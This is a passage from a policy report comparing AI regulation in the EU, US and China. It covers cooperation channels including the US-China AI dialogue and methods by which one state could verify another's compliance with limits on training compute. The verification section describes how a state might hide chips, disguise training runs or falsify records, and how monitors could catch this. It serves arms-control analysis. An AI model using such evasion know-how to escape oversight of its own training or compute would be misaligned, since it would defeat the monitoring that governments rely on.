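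In California, a company must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with sales of €10 billion, a European fine could be far larger.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

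Since January 2026, Illinois law has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment and has required them to give notice when they use AI to recruit. These duties fall on employers, not on the maker of the hiring tool, but employers will presumably ask the maker for evidence.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If such challenges succeeded and Congress did not replace the laws, the United States would have very little binding AI law to compare with the European rules.

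### China

In China, a company has to deal with the authorities before it opens a generative AI service to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that use AI to generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, so a model that a Chinese laboratory never offers to the public can stay outside them, however capable it is.

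A public chatbot will normally count as a service that can influence public opinion. Its provider must then take two steps:

1. It files information about the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.
2. It carries out a security assessment, which the authorities review.

TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, sets out what such an assessment involves. It lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a list of questions it should answer.

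The EU and California lack numerical thresholds like these, but none of these thresholds measures how much a model could help someone break into a network. The AI Office would therefore learn little from a high score about the risks in its code of practice. The European test report would also be of little use to a Chinese official who needed to know how the model answers questions about the Communist Party.

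China has since replaced the document with a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but a company that wants approval still has good reason to follow it because it sets out what reviewers expect. The approval procedure gives this voluntary standard force, as citation in the Official Journal does for standards in Europe.

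China has a mandatory national standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025. Since September 2025, services have had to add visible or audible labels to certain kinds of AI-generated content. They must also put hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the content as synthetic and name the provider.

If the model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. Officials can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. They can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. If a company serves Chinese users from abroad without following the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block the service.

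China addresses the dangers at the centre of California's law and the EU code mostly in guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, began in 2024 as a non-binding document from TC260, the committee that also wrote the test rules above. Version 2.0, from 2025, discussed the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chinese and Western experts therefore share some concerns, but this does not produce test results that a regulator could accept. The framework may still matter a great deal later, because TC260 could turn parts of it into standards.

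### Countries that combine or connect the models

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines elements of more than one region's rules. It imposes special duties on "high-impact" uses, much like the EU's high-risk category, and requires labels on generated content. It also imposes safety duties on the largest models, and the government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

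Singapore and Japan have tried to connect existing systems. In 2023, Singapore published a crosswalk, a table that matches its AI Verify testing framework to NIST's framework, and Japan's AI Safety Institute did the same for Japanese business guidelines in 2024. Neither table obliges an American or European authority to accept a Singaporean or Japanese assessment.

### Where the requirements coincide and conflict

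The company can reuse more evidence between Europe and the United States in frontier safety than in any other area. It can run one set of cyberattack tests, put the full results in its report to the AI Office, publish a summary for California and offer the model to CAISI. It would have to adapt the documents, but probably not repeat the tests.

Incident reporting is one example of this adaptation. If a model contributes to someone's death, the EU code allows up to 10 days for a first report, and New York's law allows 72 hours. A company can meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one, but it still has to check several definitions of an incident and report to different authorities.

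The clearest conflict is over political content. The Chinese assessment requires a model to avoid answers that the state considers subversive. A US presidential order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek counted how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. An answer that helps a model pass the Chinese assessment could therefore count against it in the United States. A company serving both markets would need at least two versions, and testing one would reveal little about the political answers of the other.

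This conflict doesn't show that the regions disagree about biological weapons or cyberattacks. China's binding rules for public chatbots don't require the same tests, so the table lists such cases as having no counterpart.

| Requirement | EU | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier safety** | | | | |
| Plan for severe risks | The code requires a framework with risk tiers | California requires a published framework | Guidance only | EU and US can be mapped; no binding Chinese counterpart |
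| Tests for dangerous abilities | Mandatory for models with systemic risk | California requires a summary of risk assessments; CAISI testing is voluntary | The public-service assessment centres on content | EU and US can be mapped; no direct Chinese counterpart |
| Incident reports | To the AI Office | To state authorities | Illegal content must be reported | EU and US can be mapped; China's duty has a different subject |
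| **Content control** | | | | |
| Labels on synthetic content | Machine-readable marks | No general federal duty | Visible or audible labels and metadata | EU and China can be mapped |
| Political answers | No equivalent approval test | Neutrality rule for federal purchases | Must respect "core socialist values" | US and China conflict |
| Sexual images without consent | Bans systems that make them without adequate safeguards | Federal law bans publishing them | Bans obscene content and violations of image rights | The aims coincide; the duties can be mapped |
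| **Rights protection** | | | | |
| Training data and copyright | Public summary and copyright policy | No general federal duty to publish a summary | Lawful sources; officials can ask for details | EU and China can be mapped in part |
| Discrimination in hiring | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Illinois bars discriminatory use by employers | Providers must take steps to prevent discrimination | The aims coincide; the duties can be mapped in part |

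## Where rival governments still work together

China asks developers for very different evidence from Europe or California, yet Chinese, American and European experts still write AI standards in the same committees. Their governments also meet at the United Nations, at summits and, since September 2026, in a US-China dialogue on AI. These are the main channels now in operation:

| Channel | Who belongs | What it has produced | Is anyone bound? |
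|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international AI standards committee | National standards bodies of about 40 countries, including the US, China and many EU states | 44 published standards by July 2026 | Only where a law or contract relies on a standard |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | More than 190 governments, plus companies | Technical "Recommendations" | Only where a law or contract relies on one |
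| Network of government AI testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Joint tests of AI models | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | Summaries of evidence, and discussion | No |
| AI summits | Whichever governments attend | Declarations | No |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | A first round of talks and an agreement to set up the channel | Both have made a written commitment, but not a treaty |

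### How a proposal becomes an international standard

ISO and IEC set up SC 42 in 2017, and the American body ANSI runs its secretariat. Each country has one vote, which its national standards body casts, so China's vote counts as much as Luxembourg's. The EU has no vote of its own. A text normally goes through five steps:

1. A national body proposes a standard and names someone to lead the project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five members must also promise to supply experts.
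2. A working group writes the text. National bodies nominate the experts, who take part in a personal capacity.
3. National bodies comment on a committee draft, and the working group revises it until no major objection remains.
4. All the national members of ISO and IEC can vote on the next draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count.
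5. If the draft still needs technical changes, members vote once more on a final text. ISO and IEC then publish it.

The process often takes about three years, which is a long time in AI. It also makes it hard for one country to impose a text on the others. If, for example, 40 national bodies vote on a draft, 11 votes against would stop it. CEN has members in 34 countries, so European bodies voting together could probably block any Chinese or American draft, while China alone could not block one. When ISO and IEC publish a standard that China proposed, most of Europe has usually either supported it or had no strong objection.

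A country that "leads" a standard has usually proposed it and supplied the project leader or editor. The editor prepares the early text, sorts the comments and suggests how to answer them. This gives the editor's country some influence, because other experts have to argue for changes to the editor's draft. But the editor can't overrule the working group, and the national bodies still have to vote for the result. Governments can also define leading broadly, for instance by claiming it when experts from several countries share the work.

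### China's 78 standards

At its press conference on 24 November 2026, China's market regulator also announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, 29 of them are foundational and cover subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing, and 15 Chinese technical bodies worked on them. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that China has nearly 400 experts registered with the relevant ISO bodies.

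Neither report lists the 78 standards or gives the number published. The Chinese phrase 牵头研制 means "taking the lead in developing", so it could include drafts. SC 42 had published only 44 standards from all countries combined by July. The 78 must therefore include unfinished texts, texts from other committees, or both.

A reader could easily overestimate the figure, as one of the regulator's own examples shows. Global Times reports that China and several other countries have "jointly developed" a guideline on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and model poisoning. It then calls the guideline the first international standards *proposal* on governing generative AI, so the guideline may still face several votes.

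To measure influence, a researcher would need the same count for the United States, Germany and others, and some evidence of who uses the standards, because one standard that a regulator relies on may matter more than 20 that nobody cites. The count is better evidence of effort, since a government that wanted to abandon the shared system would have little reason to register 400 experts in it. Taking part doesn't, however, oblige China to use the results.

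The ITU's members are governments, and developing countries with few technical experts often adopt its Recommendations as national policy. Chinese companies have proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and smart cities. A standard that European and American regulators ignore could therefore become normal practice in parts of Africa or Asia.

### Joint testing without China

Standards committees rarely work at the level of detail that frontier testing needs. Two laboratories can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores because one phrased the instructions differently or gave the model more attempts. Government testing institutes have been working together to reduce this problem since November 2024, when nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

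The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise in 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, on several languages and on whether it invented facts about a text they gave it. Small differences in method affected the results. Singapore and Japan led a second exercise in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Swahili. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and people had to check the AI models that the institutes used as graders.

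A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The institutes examined whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyberattacks. They found that a pass or fail result was not enough, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, so testers also had to read the record of what it did.

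Without this work, a Japanese regulator could not do much with a British test report. But no member has to accept another's findings, so it falls well short of mutual recognition, an agreement to accept each other's test results or certificates without making the rules identical.

China is not a member of the network, and India was not among its founders. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The network's members can still test Chinese models that anyone can download, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. But they don't compare methods with the Chinese laboratories that assessed the same models, so neither side learns why their results differ.

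### The UN, the summits and China's own organisation

China is enthusiastic about working on AI through the United Nations, while the United States is reluctant. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. The panel does not cover military AI. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, but the panel still includes American scientists.

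The Global Dialogue is open to every UN member. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Governments can use it to compare policies, but it cannot make binding rules.

China and the United States disagree about what such bodies are for. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said on 28 September that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance, alongside talks with Washington, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the United States asked the G20 group of large economies not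 to govern AI.

Summits have produced broader agreement, but on less substantive commitments. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A year earlier, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The New Delhi text is voluntary and deals mostly with access to AI, skills and economic benefits, so a country could endorse it without changing how it tests AI models.

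China has meanwhile been building its own forum. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. A year later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in the same city, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing ones, according to Asia Times (2026). A partnership could mean cheap models, training for officials or common technical rules. Only common rules would directly affect whether countries can accept each other's evidence of safety, and it is unclear from the total how many partners agreed to any.

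In September 2026, another group, made up of twenty countries and the EU, called for AI to remain under human control, possibly with a global oversight body. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column, lists Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among them. The United States, China and India did not sign. The call is not binding, and nearly all the companies that build the most capable models are in countries that did not sign. Still, it shows that a fairly mixed group of governments would consider common oversight, including some that buy AI from both the United States and China.

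### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The US-China talks on AI go back to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The following week, Guo confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the two sides kept chip export controls out of those talks, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

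China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the first dialogue on AI between China and the United States. Its spokesman said the dialogue was part of the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This explains why a finance minister leads the American side.

Both governments published the results of President Xi's visit to Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quotes the two texts, which are almost the same:

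| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

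"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text keeps "AI", as does *Urgent* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The difference probably doesn't affect what the two sides intend to discuss. It would be more awkward in a technical agreement, where an inspector or engineer has to know which systems the text covers.

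A bigger gap is that the White House did not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what notice each side would have to give. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, American officials might use the channel to explain that it was an accident. But neither published text sets a deadline for doing so or requires them to share the company's records.

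The details seem to have remained open after the summit. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose. The September texts are best read as a commitment to build a channel, and neither is evidence that anyone has used one.

### What officials have only said

The promise most relevant to test evidence comes from a speech on 10 November, when Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that "we also expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the remarks under an AI-generated summary that made a stronger claim, that the dialogue "will share testing methods". Bessent stated one side's expectation, not an agreement, and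 the two governments could exchange best practices in a slide presentation without showing each other a test or a result.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's written account of the meeting included a pledge to cooperate more on AI. The US government had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks together and keep AI under human control.

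Bessent gave more detail on CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both phrases, which would lead to quite different rules. A rule for "any military decisions" might cover software that decides which drone images an analyst sees first, while a rule for "major military actions" would require a person only for something like ordering an attack.

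VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, points out that no written statement from the meeting includes the military understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (roughly, "An algorithm must not decide on life and death"). The Czech report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

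In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. That agreement is a firmer precedent than the Shenzhen understanding, which is much broader but so far is known only from one official's description of a private conversation.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News (2026), in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"). The Taiwanese newspaper reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round, and that the two teams had discussed the new agenda and participant list online and in person. The date comes from a single report, and there seems to be no public account of what the November round produced.

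Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the governments should use the talks to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. His article was titled *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), roughly "China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next". His proposal would bring the dialogue much closer to standards than an incident channel does, because officials use that channel only after something has gone wrong.

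### Do these channels limit a split or entrench one?

On an optimistic reading, regular contact makes a complete break less likely. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the resulting working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Fudan University (2026) similarly argued after the May summit that it had helped move AI into a more pragmatic dialogue and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

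Events in November give this reading some support. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The presidents still met three days later and discussed AI, so the channel stayed open through at least one serious quarrel.

Other observers see competing forums. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China is using the UN and its own initiatives to spread rules that favour its companies. They add that cheap Chinese models that anyone can download could entrench Chinese standards abroad. They cite a Chinese safety benchmark with a category for "sensitive politics", which includes questions about territory. A country that adopted such a benchmark along with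 the models would be checking political content under the label of safety.

Wong and Fedasiuk write from the standpoint of American strategy and want Washington to take part in more international forums. They concede that China's engagement may have been more performance than substance, which weakens the idea that a Chinese bloc of standards already exists. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) belongs to the same camp, as its title indicates.

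After Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described AI as a race between democracies and authoritarian states, the Chinese official Guo condemned "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". An opinion piece in The Straits Times, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, interprets Beijing's position as a demand for an equal role when governments set standards. The Indian Express column argues from an Indian point of view that rules made without China would create a Western club and encourage China to form its own bloc.

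Each reading fits some layers of the regimes better than others. In SC 42, the three regions still vote on the same texts, which helps keep vocabulary and management standards close. Frontier testing seems closer to the pessimistic reading. The institutes that compare methods work without China, China's partnerships don't include the United States, and the two sides have no channel for sharing test results. The US-China dialogue could become that channel if the two governments ran the same test on the same model and compared results, but they have agreed in writing only to exchange views and report incidents.

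Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gives senior officials a regular occasion to discuss AI, and the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses over chips or rare earths, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

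## How one state could check another's AI development

The written commitments between the United States and China don't allow either country to check on the other. This will matter if they want to limit AI development, because a government is unlikely to hold back its developers when it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same. Harack and colleagues compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but don't cooperate because neither can rely on the other.

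A limit on training compute is the simplest rule with which to illustrate verification. Suppose two states, A and B, agree that nobody on their territory may train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The figure is illustrative but within the range of existing proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that would ban training runs above limits between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. Each state has to declare its chips and data centres, and the other has to confirm that the list is complete, find out what the chips are doing, and resolve any doubts.

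A state that wants to cheat will do so at whichever of these steps it is least likely to get caught, so the whole system is only about as reliable as its weakest step, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND.

### Declaring chips and data centres

State A starts by listing its large data centres, the chips in them and the companies that own them. It also has to record the program, the data and the resulting model for every large job the chips have run.

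The list is less sensitive than the records of use. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. The records include model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model.

Instead of handing these records over, State A can give B a hash of each one, which is a short string of characters calculated from the data. This commits A to one account of what its chips did without revealing the details, because B can't work backwards from the hash to the data. If B's inspectors later examine the data under controlled conditions, they can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the data.

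A registry would track each AI chip from the factory to its destruction. This is practical for new chips because few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that this concentration may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. If A opened a factory that B's inspectors could not enter, B's copy of the registry would soon be out of date.

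The chips themselves could help keep the registry accurate. A server at a known location sends a chip a coded query and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method works only if nobody can extract the secret key that each chip uses to sign its replies.

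### How many hidden chips would matter

Before B looks for undeclared chips, it needs to know how many would be enough to break the agreement. The length of a training run is:

days = C ÷ (N × R × U × 86,400)

C is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips, and R is the number of operations a chip can perform per second at full speed. U is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. A day has 86,400 seconds.

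Assume for illustration that R is 10^15, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, U is 40%, the limit is 10^26 operations, and A has declared 100,000 chips. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a run at the limit takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on all the declared chips. The table repeats the calculation for other limits, with power use based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s.

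| Limit (operations) | Time for 100,000 declared chips to reach it | Undeclared chips needed to reach it in a year | Power those chips would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 79 | 0.08 MW |
| 10^25 | 2.9 days | 790 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 7,900 | 8 MW |
| 10^27 | 289 days | 79,000 | 79 MW |

The calculation also shows how closely B must watch the chips A has declared. Twenty-nine days is 8% of a year, so if B can't account for 8% of the declared chips' time, a forbidden run could fit into the gap. If A had a million chips, a gap of 0.8% would be enough. Checking a larger fleet therefore takes more precision as well as more inspectors.

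A could also split a forbidden run between declared and undeclared chips, so that each part looks too small to matter. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin at each step, such as treating anything above half the limit as a possible violation.

### Looking for undeclared chips

A state can begin checking a rival's AI development without the rival's cooperation. Its satellites can photograph the rival's buildings and measure their heat, and its intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants. Large data centres stand out because they need far more cooling equipment than other buildings of their size, but a small one can look like a hospital or supermarket from above.

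Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. Their estimate rests on one open-source study, in which an image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and none below. A hidden training run at the 10^26 limit would use about 8 MW if it lasted a year, and might escape notice. A three-month run would need about 32,000 chips and 32 MW, which would be much easier to see.

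Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but the 10 MW figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state is trying to hide sites, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

It may therefore be easier to track chips than to search for buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. They also expect that distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, will let many small sites do the job of a large one.

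Public records already account for most of the chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. Most of those are probably in the ordinary data centres of smaller companies, but a million is more than 100 times the 7,900 needed in the example. A registry that started today would therefore also need a thorough search for older chips.

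People who work at a hidden site could also reveal it. B might ask to interview engineers, or the agreement might protect and reward staff who report violations. Neither requires new technology, but success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are to their government.

### What the declared chips are doing

B's inspectors can visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. But they can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is answering customers' questions or training a model. Even if they knew it was training, they would still have to find out the run's size, because the agreement allows training below the limit.

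A chip's power use can help show whether it is training an AI model. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained AI models, ran them or did unrelated work. A classifier distinguished the three kinds of work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

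The experiment also included four attempts to disguise training as ordinary use. When tested on each disguise after being trained on the other three, a classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four. For the hardest, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and an extra detection rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. If the same slowdowns applied to the invented state A, its forbidden run would take up 11% to 26% of its declared chips' time over a year instead of 8%, making the run harder to hide.

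These results come from one chip, and nobody has shown that they hold in a data centre with 100,000. The probe also has to sit right next to the chip, so A would have to let B install and guard a very large number of probes. It would be far more convenient to use the power readings that chips already provide, but the operator controls the software that collects them and could falsify the figures.

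**Network monitoring** tracks the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash all this traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting state. An optical splitter would let the inspected state read the same signal and confirm that the device sent nothing else. The device would not stop a forbidden training run inside the building, but it would make the finished model very hard to take out unnoticed. It is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

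**Re-running part of the work** checks the hashes against what the chips did. B picks records at random, and A supplies the data behind them to a facility that both sides trust, which repeats the calculation. If the result doesn't match, the record was false. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The size of the data centre makes no difference. If 8% of the records were false, as they might be if A had disguised the forbidden run in the example, 36 checks would give a 95% chance.

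*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a similar system for customers who pay a company to adapt its private model to their needs. The customer picks part of the training, and a protected processor recalculates it and compares the result with the recorded values. The comparison has to allow for small differences because AI chips round numbers differently from one run to the next. States would have to agree on how large a difference to allow, since a dishonest state would try to hide cheating within that margin.

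Random checks work well against false records, but they cannot catch jobs that were never recorded. B therefore also has to show that the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips could have done, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The power readings help check this.

**Features built into the chips** could do much of this more directly, for example by counting operations or signing a record of each job. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected area that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a determined state. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections. Hardware faults usually can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

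### Resolving doubts

No set of sensors will give a clear answer every time. If Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% accuracy held across 100,000 chips, the classifier would misclassify 3,000 of them at any given moment. B could take more readings, but it would still have to decide how much suspicion justifies an accusation.

Suppose one of state A's data centres uses 12% more power than its declared jobs should need. The cause might be a faulty sensor, a badly written program or a secret training run. Baker and colleagues propose that state B first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site. If that doesn't settle the matter, B could demand closer monitoring there, a temporary shutdown of the chips or, in the most severe case, a partial penalty. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter and would require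 chips to be switched off wherever inspectors could not get enough assurance.

B would also want to know whether A's government was involved. If a company on A's territory breaks the rule and A reports it promptly, the government probably wasn't behind it. If B finds the violation first, A's silence looks suspicious. The planned US-China incident channel might suit such reports, although the two governments haven't agreed to use it for that.

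### How soon these checks could be ready

The table draws on assessments by Ansari; Baker and colleagues; Harack and colleagues; and Scher and Thiergart. The times assume that governments want the system to work.

| Mechanism | What it reveals | Secrets it exposes | Readiness and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Large sites, power supply, some hidden activity | Possibly the inspecting state's own sources, if it has to prove a claim | In use now |
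| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and roughly where it is | The size and location of a state's AI capacity | Needs engineering but no new science; older chips take longer to find |
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips, signs of tampering | Layout and security of the site | Possible now, if the state grants access |
| Power monitoring | Total activity, and perhaps training | Patterns of use | Works now for whole sites; sensors for individual chips are at the laboratory stage |
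| Network monitoring | Fixed evidence of the data going in and out | Little if only hashes leave, much if the device is insecure | Months for a demonstration; time to equip large data centres unknown |
| On-chip features | The most detailed record of each job | Potentially weights, data and code | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |
| Re-running samples in a neutral facility | Whether declared jobs are genuine | Weights and code enter the facility | Needs a trusted facility and further research; probably several years |
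| Staff interviews and whistleblowing | Hidden sites, false records, intentions | Whatever the staff know | Can start quickly; reliability uncertain |

If chip companies started now, on-chip features would become common between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by then, making it harder to get every producer to include them.

In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about devices outside the chip, which might take as little as several months to design, build and install. These devices don't need the latest manufacturing methods, so two rivals could produce them together or inspect them closely. But Harack and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of monitoring whole networks this way.

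Harack and colleagues built their conclusions on four pessimistic assumptions:

- Companies will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

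Even under these assumptions, they expected five years of serious effort to be enough for data centres. For AI-enabled weapons, the same effort would improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited". States could already verify an agreement to pool resources, such as a joint research project, because the members would see what happened to their contributions.

Scher and Thiergart also think verification is feasible, but they call checking for large training runs difficult. They assume strong political will on both sides and a well-resourced state that is trying to cheat. Most of the methods they examined would need years of research before anyone could use them. They argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so inspectors could start work while engineers are still developing the sensors.

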